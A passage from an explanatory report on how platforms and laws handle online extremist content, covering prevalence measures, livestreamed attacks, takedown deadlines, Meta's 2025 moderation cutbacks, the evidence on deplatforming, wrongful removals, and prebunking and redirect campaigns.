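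Prevalence avoids both problems. A company estimates it by having reviewers judge a sample of what people viewed, which includes material that the software missed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 puts violent and graphic content at 20 to 21 of every 10,000 views on Facebook. YouTube's equivalent, the violative view rate, was up to 18 in 10,000 in late 2020, down from 72 three years earlier, according to The Verge Today's *Youtube violative view rate transparency stat*.

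Rare material is hard to measure by random sampling. If one view in 10,000 is of terrorist content, a sample of 10,000 views has a 37% chance of containing none. Prevalence also measures violations of the company's own rules, so it can change when the rules do. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 after the company tightened its policy on gambling videos.

None of these measures shows how often a company removes something by mistake. Meta now publishes its precision, which averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one removal in 11 or 12 was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also reports that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both statements can be true. If a platform removes 500 of 100,000 posts and 45 of those removals are mistakes, 9% of its removals are wrong, but it has wrongly removed only 0.045% of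 all posts. The precision figures cover all kinds of content, so precision for terrorist content could be higher or lower.

### Why the EU's records look slower

The audit of the EU's moderation database found an average delay of eight days for terrorist content on TikTok, which seems to conflict with the company removing about 94% of videos within a day. One reason for the difference is that a few very late removals can raise the average a lot while barely changing the share removed within a day. For example, if TikTok removed 94 of 100 videos after an hour and the other six after 130 days, it would have removed 94% within a day, but the average delay would be almost eight days.

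The two figures also cover different videos. TikTok's percentage covers everything it removes under its own rules, whereas the audit covered only content that the company treated as illegal. TikTok may make that decision after a complaint from a user or an authority, which usually means that its automated systems had already missed the post. The audit therefore probably contains a larger proportion of the hardest cases than TikTok's figure, which also includes the easiest ones.

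The company figure is probably the better guide for ordinary banned videos, but the audit may be more accurate for extremist videos that get past the first automated check.

### Livestreamed attacks

Livestreamed attacks give platforms very little time to respond. In March 2019, the Christchurch attacker streamed on Facebook for 17 minutes without interruption, to fewer than 200 live viewers. Over the next 24 hours, Facebook's software blocked four out of five copies of the video at upload, but the rest went online.

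In May 2022, Twitch cut off the livestream of the Buffalo shooting within two minutes, a large improvement over earlier cases, but the video still spread. One copy on another site, Streamable, drew more than three million views before the site removed it.

Cutting off a livestream early reduces the number of people who might record it, but a single recording is enough for the footage to spread. If each live viewer has a 5% chance of recording the stream (an invented figure), 200 viewers will almost certainly produce at least one recording. With 20 viewers, the chance is still 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real risk may be higher, since attackers can send the link to sympathisers in advance.

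Before members of GIFCT can share hashes of an attacker's footage, its Operating Board has to make a formal decision. GIFCT then checks the material and tells its members and the relevant governments that it is circulating. It acted on the day of each of the four attacks in this table:

| Attack | What happened to the stream | Hashes in the database at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, 2019 | Ran for 17 minutes without interruption | 90,772 |
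| Buffalo, 2022 | Twitch cut it within two minutes | 46,280 |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Time to interruption not given by GIFCT | 99 |
| Odintsovo, Russia, December 2025 | Time to interruption not given by GIFCT | 6,652 |

The 2025 attacks in Pirkkala and Odintsovo were both stabbings. Their low hash counts are not proof that platforms contained the footage, because hashes do not record how many people posted or watched it. The attacks also differed in how much attention they received, and the database had less time to collect versions of the later ones.

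GIFCT has activated its incident response 35 times since 2019, but members could share hashes of attackers' footage in only 13 of those cases. In the other 22, the attacker had not produced such footage or too little about the event was clear. For these, GIFCT sends members information about the event and, where relevant, the attacker's online accounts. It issued such an advisory after the shooting of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Bystanders had filmed the killing, so the rules for sharing an attacker's footage did not apply.

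The response by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) can stop thousands of later uploads to the large platforms, but it cannot reach copies that people have already sent to private groups or posted on gore sites.

### When the legal clock starts

Legal deadlines mostly begin when somebody notifies the company, and not when a user posts the content.

| Law | Time allowed | When it starts |
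|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content, applied since 2022 | One hour | When the company receives an official removal order |
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act, 2017–2024 | 24 hours for obviously illegal content, usually seven days for the rest | When the company receives a complaint |
| France's Avia law, 2020, mostly struck down | 24 hours for obviously illegal hate speech, one hour for terrorist content | When a user or an authority notifies the company |
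| EU Digital Services Act, fully applied since 2024 | No fixed number of hours | When the company receives a notice or learns of the content in another way |
| UK Online Safety Act, duties in force since 2025 | No fixed number of hours | Partly when a user posts the content |

The one-hour rule is the strictest. *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that, according to the European Commission's evaluation of the regulation, member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders and almost 190,000 voluntary referrals between July 2023 and October 2026. If this count uses the same method as the Commission's earlier one, the number of referrals has nearly doubled since December 2025.

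As of April 2025, companies had taken the content down after 92% of the removal orders. This is good evidence that orders work once authorities send them, but it does not show how many removals took place within the hour or how long people could watch the material before an official found it.

The regulation also requires a company to take preventive measures if an authority decides that its service is exposed to terrorist content, for example because the company has received two or more final removal orders in a year. The company can choose automated detection, but the regulation does not require it.

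Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave large platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content after a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. The Digital Services Act has since replaced most of it. France's parliament passed a similar law, known as the Avia law, in May 2020, but the Constitutional Council struck down its main provisions a month later. The council objected that companies would have to judge legality within 24 hours under threat of heavy fines, and would therefore remove lawful speech to be safe. It also rejected the one-hour deadline for terrorist content, because an official alone would decide what was illegal and a company would have no time to get a court's view. The EU adopted its own one-hour rule in 2021.

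The Digital Services Act covers all illegal content but sets no general deadline for removing it. A platform must deal with notices promptly and carefully, and can become liable if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up. Governments may not require platforms to monitor everything their users post. The largest services, which reach about 10% of the EU's population each month, must also assess and reduce the risks their systems create. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to this group in August 2026.

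How soon a platform is notified also depends on how easy it is to report a post. Kitson (2026), in *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, reports that users previously needed 11 to 20 clicks to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta agreed to reduce that to two after the Commission threatened a fine. Easier reporting could let Meta learn about a post sooner, if someone who sees it wants to report it.

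TikTok responded quickly to most reports in a test under the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, but the test did not measure how long posts had been up before testers reported them. According to Digital Policy Alert, testers sent 362 notices, of which 241 were valid. TikTok reviewed about nine out of ten within 24 hours. It removed 84% of the content reported through special channels for designated organisations, but only 68% of that reported through the ordinary channels that most people use. The test covered illegal hate speech, not terrorist propaganda.

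The UK's law comes closest to covering the whole time a post is online. Companies must use proportionate systems to minimise how long certain kinds of illegal content, including terrorist content, stay on their services. They must also remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom's codes of practice set out how companies can meet these duties. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that more services should use hash matching for terrorist content, and that moderators should be available whenever users can livestream.

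### What changed at Meta in 2025

In January 2025, Meta decided to search for fewer kinds of content automatically. It kept proactive detection for what it considers the most serious violations, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less serious violations, it would generally wait for a user's report. According to ASIS International, Meta scaled back its searches for violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment. Meta said it made the change because its systems had removed too much legitimate speech.

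The decision probably changed little for terrorist content. But a white supremacist rant that names no banned group may now count as hateful conduct and stay up until someone reports it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tried to measure the effect of Meta reducing its content moderation. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, the group's researchers collected nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party. They used language models to find abusive comments and compared the six months before the change with the six months after. Threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600.

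But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had started to recommend more political content. Dividing by the totals changes the picture:

| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
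| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats and hate became about 70% more common as a share of comments, while bullying did not become more common. That is a much smaller change than the fourfold rise in the headline, though lawmakers and their readers did face four times as many threats. The language models classified comments correctly about 79% of the time, so the individual counts are rough. The study also can't fully separate the effects of the change in moderation from those of the change in recommendations or of political events, since there was a presidential election in the first six months and a new government in the next six.

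Meta replied that its own data showed a stable prevalence of hate speech throughout 2025, and that it could not comment fully without reviewing the research in detail. Its figure and CCDH's can both be right. Prevalence covers views across the whole platform, and comments about 100 politicians are a tiny part of that, so prevalence could stay flat even if abuse in those comments grew sharply.

Meta's transparency reports also show that user reports made up for few of the lost automatic removals. Meta's systems automatically removed 35 million pieces of harmful content in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if every additional report had led to a removal, reports would have replaced less than 3% of the lost removals. Some of those lost removals would have been mistakes, and Meta's *Integrity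 Reports, Second Quarter 2025* says the company cut its weekly enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%.

Data on graphic violence show the effects of automated detection more clearly, although most graphic violence is not extremist content. Meta reported in mid-2025 that its prevalence on Facebook had increased because of changes meant to reduce mistakes. In the last quarter of that year, the company adjusted its proactive detection, and prevalence fell by about a fifth, from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%. It then rose to 0.20–0.21% by the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to world events. Both changes in detection and world events can therefore measurably affect what people see.

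Some evidence also suggests that Meta weakened enforcement against extremist groups, even though terrorism remained a priority. Social Media Today noted that Meta acted on less "Dangerous Organizations" content in the second quarter of 2025. The drop may mean that Meta missed more, that it made fewer mistakes or that users posted less. According to Israel National News, the ADL blames the January decision for pro-Hitler posts that drew millions of views on Instagram. But the view counts alone don't establish what Meta would have caught under its old system.

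In March 2026 Meta also narrowed its rules on conspiracy movements. It said it would remove content about QAnon and Antifa when a post also contains signs of a threat, and it moved enforcement against violence-inducing conspiracy networks into its policy on violence and incitement. Violence and incitement is one of the three areas where Meta cut back automatic detection in 2025, so more of this material may now stay up until somebody reports it.

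## What does removal leave untouched?

Removing a post leaves its author free to post again and its audience free to look for something similar. Platforms therefore also ban accounts and whole groups, a measure called deplatforming. A ban prevents future posts from those accounts, so they can't spread while awaiting removal. But banned people keep their views and contacts, and they can still use most of the internet. Studies mostly report good results on the platform that issued the ban, but those that follow people to other sites are less encouraging.

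### Two banned forums on Reddit

In 2015, Reddit closed several of its user-run forums, called subreddits, for harassment. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied two of them in *You Can't Stay Here*. r/CoonTown was a racist forum that hosted extremist content, and its members wrote approvingly about shooting Black people. r/fatpeoplehate ridiculed overweight people but had nothing to do with political violence.

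The researchers paired each of the forums' 25,558 users with a Reddit user who had never posted there but whose account had a similar age, number of posts and score from other users' votes. They then compared how the two groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences, so any change the groups shared would not count as an effect of the ban. To measure hateful language, they used software to list the 100 words most typical of each forum. Human raters then kept only the words used mostly as hate speech, 23 for r/CoonTown and 18 for r/fatpeoplehate.

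Before the bans, the forums' users wrote these words far more often than their pairs did. Afterwards the gap was 81% smaller for r/CoonTown and 91% smaller for r/fatpeoplehate. More of the forums' users than of their pairs also left Reddit:

| | Stopped posting | Deleted their account |
|---|---|---|
| r/CoonTown users | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Their pairs | 15.7% | 13.4% |
| r/fatpeoplehate users | 21.2% | 12.0% |
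| Their pairs | 10.5% | 11.2% |

Many users who stayed on Reddit became more active in other forums, but hateful words did not become significantly more common there, either among the newcomers or among existing members. Users also set up copies of the banned forums, but Reddit closed some and the rest died out within weeks.

The 81–91% drop probably overstates how much people changed. Their most hateful posts had presumably been in the forums that Reddit closed, so part of the drop was automatic. The word lists also came from those forums' slang, so a user who expressed the same contempt in different words would have counted as using less hate speech. Chandrasekharan and colleagues claim only that the ban worked for Reddit. They found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames on Voat, a rival site with looser rules, and wrote that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem".

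When Reddit closed a much larger number of forums in 2020, about 15% of the affected users left the site for good, according to research by Cima and colleagues that *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites.

### Removing a group's leaders

Facebook has tried removing a hate group's core members all at once, so that nobody remains to rebuild the network. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examined six such operations, each of which removed several hundred people. Both researchers worked for Meta and had access to records unavailable to outsiders. They followed 26,359 people who had recently interacted with the removed members or had seen more than four of their posts.

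The operations took place on different dates, depending on how quickly investigators could gather evidence. This let Thomas and Wahedi compare people whose group had just lost its leaders with people whose group was still intact. Before the removals, members of these audiences saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day. The average then fell by nearly half a post, or about a tenth. They still saw less hateful material when the researchers left out posts by the removed members, and they interacted less with one another.

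The quarter of the audience who had viewed the most posts from the removed members reacted differently at first, seeing and writing more hateful posts than before. Within two months, they too were seeing and writing fewer than before the removals. A study lasting only a few weeks would have found only the initial backlash.

This is some of the best evidence that a ban affects people who were not themselves banned, and the groups involved were closer to extremism than the partisan channels in most other research. But the study covers only Facebook and relied on Facebook's own classifier to decide which posts were hateful, and outside researchers can't check the individual records. Thomas and Wahedi argue that if the closest followers had found the group elsewhere, they would have become less active on Facebook straight away, but people can follow a group elsewhere and stay just as active on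 Facebook.

### Twitter after the Capitol riot

Twitter, now X, banned about 70,000 accounts, including Donald Trump's, in the days after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, followed a panel of more than 500,000 American users whose identities they had checked against voter records. They counted links to websites known for false news, so the study covers political misinformation, only some of it connected to an extremist movement.

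After the January 6 riots, Twitter banned 1,361 people in a panel of 599,686, or about one in 440. Those banned had shared 24% of the panel's misinformation, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*. Sharing of misinformation links then fell by about half, according to Northeastern University's *Banning Twitter users reduced misinformation and improved discourse after Jan. 6*. If everyone else had carried on as before, the bans would have cut sharing by only about a quarter, so roughly half of the fall seems to have come from people Twitter had not banned.

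Some people who had followed a banned account shared less misinformation than before, and others left the platform. About 650 members of the panel had been sharing QAnon material, and two weeks later only about 200 were, according to *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), a summary from the University of California, Riverside.

The bans came within days of a riot that dominated the news, and some people may have stopped sharing election rumours because of what they saw on television. McCabe and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the fall the bans caused. Most groups of users shared ordinary conservative and liberal news about as often as before, which makes it less likely that people were simply posting less about politics. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who studies migration between platforms, pointed out to Miller and Hendrix (2024),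 in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, that increases on other platforms may have compensated for the fall on Twitter.

In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) studied how the bans affected people's politics. They collected two years of tweets from 1,778 people who had described their politics in a survey, scored each person daily by the news sites the person linked to, and compared them with Reddit users who had behaved similarly before the riot. Immediately after the bans, the Twitter users shared links from more extreme sites, a change about as large as moving from the *Washington Post* to the left-leaning *HuffPost*. Over the following year they drifted back towards the centre, while the Reddit users showed no such trend.

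The drift resembles the short backlash on Facebook, although the scale measures partisan leaning, not support for violence. The drift may also partly reflect which users stayed. By April 2022, 443 of the 1,778 accounts were no longer active, and the missing users were more likely to be conservatives.

### Smaller communities on their own sites

Online communities sometimes move together to a new site after a platform bans or restricts them. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studies two that did so publicly: r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, and r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of a sex life. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. Organisers from both forums set up their own websites. The study compares posts from the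 120 days before each move with posts from the 120 days after it.

| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People posting on Reddit, 120 days before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People posting on the new site, 120 days after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| All posts, before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| All posts, after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |

Both communities lost most of their members and attracted fewer new ones. The Trump forum gained about 78 fewer newcomers a day, a drop of about 30%, and the incel forum gained 215 fewer. The drop in newcomers matters most for recruitment, because people browsing Reddit could come across r/Incels by chance, which few people do with a separate website.

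The effect on the number of posts is less clear. The researchers fitted a trend line to each period and compared the two lines at the moment of the move. By that measure, daily posts fell by 55% in the Trump community and 73% in the incel community. But the totals in the table fell by only about 10% for the Trump community and rose by about 15% for the incel community. Both results can be true because the trend lines measure the sudden drop, while the totals include any recovery during the next four months. The killing of George Floyd in May 2020 and the protests that followed probably increased activity on the Trump site. Gaps in the Reddit data may also make the earlier totals too low.

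The remaining members posted more per person, which could mean that the ban had motivated them to post more. To check, the researchers looked for identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites and found 8,651 in the Trump community and 286 in the incel community. These people had already been unusually active on Reddit. After the move, a typical one posted about 43% less in the Trump community and 31% less in the incel community. Most of the rise in posts per person therefore seems to come from less committed members dropping out.

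The researchers listed words for each community's favourite targets, such as "leftist" or "feminism", and used software to score how abusive the posts containing those words were. In the Trump community, the share of these posts rated toxic rose by about 42%, and members' use of "we" and "they" suggested a sharper division between insiders and outsiders. Toxicity in the incel community did not change significantly.

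A higher share of toxic posts doesn't necessarily mean more of them. The Trump community also used its target words 44% less often after the move. If the share of posts about those targets fell by the same proportion, and the total number of posts fell by 10%, the number of toxic posts about them would be about 0.90 × 0.56 × 1.42 ≈ 0.72 of what it was. This rough estimate suggests there were fewer toxic posts, read by fewer people who were more exposed to them.

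Whether this is an improvement depends on p in the earlier formula, the probability that a member comes to support violence. The Trump site kept 48% of the forum's users and the incel site about 13%. If those who left were no longer at risk, p would have to double for the remaining members of the Trump site, or rise about eightfold for those of the incel site, before the ban did more harm than good. Neither seems impossible in a small group cut off from other opinions, but nobody has measured how p changes after a ban.

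Evidence from other destinations is also mixed. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* reports that people who moved to Voat from r/fatpeoplehate and from a QAnon forum generally posted less there than they had on Reddit. But *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites an analysis in which people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic after joining Gab, a social network popular with the far right.

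Migration can also change the site that receives the newcomers. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) closely links Voat's growth to Reddit's bans and argues that newcomers may overturn a site's norms instead of adapting to them if enough arrive. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) compared several Reddit interventions and found that talk of migrating and actual activity on Voat did not always rise together, so announcements of a mass move are a poor guide to its size. The study could not track individual users between the two sites.

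### When Parler went offline

On 11 January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network used by conspiracy theorists and far-right extremists, and the site went offline for over six weeks. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) uses records from 112,705 Americans whom the Nielsen Company paid to let it track their browsing. The records include people who only read or watch, whom studies of posts miss.

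The researchers compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites, such as Gab, Rumble, 4chan and Telegram. During the shutdown, the Parler users became much more likely to visit those other sites on any given day:

| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Computer | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
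| Other fringe sites | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |

The two changes roughly cancelled out, and the overall effect on visits to fringe sites was not statistically significant. The shutdown therefore moved the audience without shrinking it. But a visit to Rumble or Telegram can be harmless, and the records don't show what people saw there. Political tension was also exceptionally high during the period.

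This result is consistent with the findings from Facebook and Reddit. A hate group on Facebook can reach people who never went looking for it, and a ban cuts off that contact. Parler's users had already chosen a fringe site and could easily switch to several similar ones. The share of viewers who find the material elsewhere, c in the earlier formula, is probably low for the casual Facebook audience and close to 1 for regular Parler users.

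### Fewer posts, same engagement

Removal can also fail even if nobody leaves the platform. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, followed 206 anti-vaccine pages and groups on Facebook from November 2019 to February 2022. In late 2020, Facebook began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and the accounts that kept posting them. By the end of the study, about a third of the pages and groups were gone.

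The researchers used data from the year before the policy to predict what would have happened without it. Posts fell to about half of the predicted number on pages and a third in groups, but engagement did not fall. In groups, engagement was 33% higher than predicted, although that rise was not significantly different from the trend in pro-vaccine groups. The remaining posts in anti-vaccine groups therefore drew, on average, about four times as much engagement as the prediction implied (1.33 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 4.2).

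Broniatowski and colleagues attribute this to Facebook's design. Pages link to one another, the people who run pages also run groups, and the news feed promotes whatever draws reactions. When Facebook removes one page, its followers can still reach the same material through another page or a group. A simulation matched the real data best when the researchers assumed that removal shifted demand to the remaining pages and groups without reducing it.

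Engagement with pages was 27% below the prediction, but the data are compatible with anything from 72% below to 90% above it. The removals also coincided with the vaccine rollout, when public interest in the subject was growing for other reasons. They targeted health claims, which have a much larger potential audience than terrorist propaganda, so a terrorist group may find it harder to replace a lost page.

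On Twitter, other accounts seem to have filled the gap. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed more than 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022. The most prominent American vaccine sceptics, the most likely targets of enforcement, produced a smaller share of tweets after the company tightened its rules. But the share from all sceptical communities rose from about 25% to 60%, and their typical tweet went from getting one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200.

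A rising share can also mean that everyone else lost interest in vaccines as the pandemic eased, and the researchers avoid saying that the policy caused the rise. Their result seems at odds with the fall McCabe and colleagues found, though the two studies measured different things. McCabe and colleagues counted links to unreliable sites around a single mass ban, while the vaccine study followed one subject for nearly three years. A ban may suppress one kind of material for weeks or months without changing what people want to read.

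### Three things that speed does not change

A platform that removed every banned post within a second would still leave borderline content up, because it breaks no rule. As Twitter tightened its policy, the prominent vaccine sceptics turned more to civil liberties, morality and politics, where they could express distrust of vaccines without making a banned claim. Saltman and Hunt report that extremists adjust in the same way. Stricter rules would catch more lawful political speech, and extremists could adjust again.

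Fast removal also does little to stop people who search for banned material. A viewer who wants an attack video can find it on a gore website, and the makers of banned videos often tell their followers where to find them. After the policy began, links from the anti-vaccine pages and groups on Facebook to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which have looser rules than the large platforms, became about three times as common. Such links also bring banned material back to mainstream platforms. Buntain and Snegovaya cite research on extreme YouTube creators who kept their removed videos on BitChute, and ordinary Twitter users shared them from there. Twitter could delete the links, but the videos would remain on BitChute.

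The third limit is that extremists know one another. Among the Facebook audiences, people who viewed the most posts by removed members were also more likely to be their Facebook friends, and those friendships can continue by phone or private chat. The organisers of r/Incels arranged their move through Discord, a chat service, and five of the 92 anti-vaccine groups on Facebook switched from public to private. These contacts may matter more than the posts, since Kenyon and colleagues found that extremists who had both online and offline influences were the most willing to use violence.

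Published evidence on displacement comes mainly from groups that stayed publicly visible. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose their two Reddit communities partly because both moved to public websites, and noted that a scattered network of private channels would have been much harder to study. Groups that split into closed chats may have developed quite differently.

### The cost of removing the wrong thing

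Because extremist posts are so rare, many flags are wrong, and some of the posts that platforms remove by mistake cannot be replaced. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, that relied heavily on videos of killings posted on social media. A classifier, or a moderator with a few seconds to decide, can mistake such footage for terrorist propaganda. When Human Rights Watch checked in 2020, about 11% of the social media posts it had cited as evidence in its reports had disappeared. Users may have deleted some of these posts themselves, but investigators lose the evidence either way. A platform can reduce this harm by keeping a private copy of what it removes, if investigators know the material existed and can get access to it.

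Errors also fall unevenly across languages. Meta hired the consultancy BSR to review its moderation decisions during the fighting between Israel and Palestinian armed groups in May 2021. BSR reported in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software searched Arabic posts more thoroughly. Meta may also have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not speak the right dialect.

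The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, tracked which comments disappeared from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden over two weeks in the summer of 2023. In its 2024 report, it judged that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that disappeared had been legal. The figures below come from *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which measured delays in the EU's takedown records. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

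| | Comments that vanished | Share of those that were legal | Legal comments lost per 1,000 posted | Illegal comments removed per 1,000 posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.6% | 99.7% | 6 | 0.02 |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.5% | 98.9% | 114 | 1.3 |
| France, Facebook | 1.2% | 92.1% | 11 | 0.9 |
| France, YouTube | 7.2% | 87.5% | 63 | 9 |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.5% | 94.6% | 5 | 0.3 |
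| Sweden, YouTube | 4.1% | 94.6% | 39 | 2.2 |

These numbers don't measure how often platforms remove comments by mistake, though they are often taken to show that platforms are wrong nine times out of ten. Truong and colleagues point out that a comment can vanish because its author or the page's owner deleted it, and the data cannot distinguish these cases from removal by the platform. Spam, insults and off-topic advertising are also mostly legal, and platforms have good reason to remove them under their own rules. A 99.7% share of legal comments is compatible with very few mistakes or with many, because the figures don't show how many of the vanished comments broke a rule. The figures also cover ordinary comments of every kind, so they are weak evidence about errors in removing terrorist content.

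The report gives some support to a narrower worry, that the threat of fines makes platforms too cautious. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, in force at the time, threatened platforms with heavy fines for leaving illegal content up, but not for removing legal content. In both German samples, about 99% or more of the comments that disappeared were legal, a higher share than in France or Sweden. We would expect this if the law had encouraged excessive caution, but two German samples aren't enough to separate the law's effect from differences in what people write or how page owners behave.

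Something similar may have happened on Facebook during the pandemic. While the company was removing anti-vaccine content, 12 of the 102 pro-vaccine pages and three of the eight pro-vaccine groups that Broniatowski and colleagues were following also disappeared. The reasons are unknown, but software or moderators may have mistaken posts that rebutted false claims for posts that made them.

Platforms reply that users can appeal and that they restore content they should not have removed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users challenge a removal, and users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body. Restoration happens on a large scale. In early 2026, TikTok restored nearly 5% as many videos as it removed.

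But a wrongly removed post doesn't regain its lost audience when it is restored. Judging by the engagement that Edelson and colleagues recorded on Facebook, a post removed within minutes and restored two days later may get at most about a sixth of the reactions it would have had, unless the feed treats it as new. For a news report or a call to a demonstration, that delay can have the same effect as permanent removal.

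The number of successful appeals also understates the number of errors, because many people never appeal. Some don't know they can, and others decide one comment isn't worth the trouble. Someone who filmed an air strike may have since died or lost the account, leaving no one to appeal the video's removal.

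## What can act earlier than removal?

Deleting a post does nothing for people who have already seen it, and an appeal rarely repairs the harm of deleting the wrong one. Platforms and researchers have therefore tried measures that act before people come across extremist material, when they search for it, when software ranks it, when they share it, and after they have come to believe it. Most of the tests used misinformation or partisan posts, not calls for violence.

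### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means showing people how a manipulation technique works before they meet it in real propaganda. Its inventors compare it to a vaccine, which exposes the body to a weakened germ. A short video might explain scapegoating with a comic example, so that viewers recognise the technique when a propagandist uses it. The video doesn't need to mention any particular claim, so it can help against propaganda that hasn't been made yet, and it doesn't depend on automated detection.

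Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test of prebunking, *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. They made five videos, each about one manipulation technique, such as emotional language, false choices or personal attacks. In six online experiments with about 6,500 people, those who watched a prebunking video were better at spotting the technique in invented posts than those who watched an unrelated video. The researchers then ran two of the videos as adverts on YouTube and asked users a test question within a day. About 22,600 people answered, and the adverts improved recognition by about 5% on average.

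People can learn to recognise a manipulation technique without getting better at rejecting falsehoods. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 7,286 people, using headlines based on real true and false news. A video about emotional manipulation helped people notice it, but helped them tell true headlines from false ones only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. Emotional tone doesn't reliably separate true news from false. This is a serious problem when countering extremist propaganda, because footage of dead civilians may be genuine even when the propagandist uses it to justify murder.

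Some warnings don't work. *Fighting fire with fire* tested a prebunk that presented conspiracy theories as the product of a plausible plot. The prebunk changed neither people's belief in conspiracy theories about climate change nor their intention to cut their carbon footprint, but it made them more likely to believe in the plot it described. The theories had no effect on belief either, so there was little harm for the warning to prevent.

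A few experiments have used extremist material. In *Vaccinating Against Hate*, Braddock (2022) warned some of 357 participants about extremist propaganda before they read any. Those who were warned found the extremist group less credible, and people who found it less credible were less willing to support it. The result is encouraging, but the study measured stated intentions among volunteers, few of whom were likely to join such a group anyway.

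Digital media literacy programmes take a broader approach, using lessons, games or public campaigns to teach people to judge what they see online. VOX-Pol's *Where next for online P/CVE?* (2026) describes a forthcoming meta-analysis of 113 studies with 113,865 participants, which found clear evidence that this teaching helps people recognise and reject misleading content. The studies cover many subjects, however, and VOX-Pol acknowledges that evidence from programmes aimed at extremism is still limited.

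In the earlier formula, a warning lowers p, the chance that watching moves someone towards supporting violence. With the same invented values, a video that stays up reaches 10,000 viewers and moves ten of them. If a 5% gain in recognition lowered p by 5%, the warning would prevent 0.5 of those ten cases on average, compared with 1.5 for the slow removal in the first example. This assumes that all 10,000 viewers see the warning first, but the people most likely to look for extremist material may be the least likely to watch it.

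### Answering a search for extremist material

The Redirect Method reaches people while they are searching for extremist material. Its operators list search terms that suggest an interest in an extremist group, such as its slogans or the titles of its films, and buy adverts that appear when someone searches for them. The adverts link to other material.

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and its partners piloted the method against Islamic State in 2016, in English and Arabic. The adverts led to existing videos, including testimony from people who had left the group and footage of life under its rule. In eight weeks the campaign reached about 320,000 people, who watched more than half a million minutes of video. YouTube later added a version of the method to its own search. According to VOX-Pol, some newer programmes offer counselling, help with finding work or mental-health support instead of videos.

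Those figures show that people clicked and watched, but not that anyone changed their mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people search for a banned group's slogan, of whom 9,500 are students, journalists or just curious, and 300 people click on the advert. All 300 could be among the 9,500. The click rate would be the same whether the campaign had dissuaded every sympathiser, dissuaded none, or irritated them into greater loyalty. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated an American campaign and found click rates similar to those of ordinary advertising, which also don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

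A proper test would show the adverts to a random half of searchers and later compare the two halves' attitudes or behaviour. This is difficult because the operators would have to find and question people who had searched for terrorist material in private, most of whom would have good reason not to answer.

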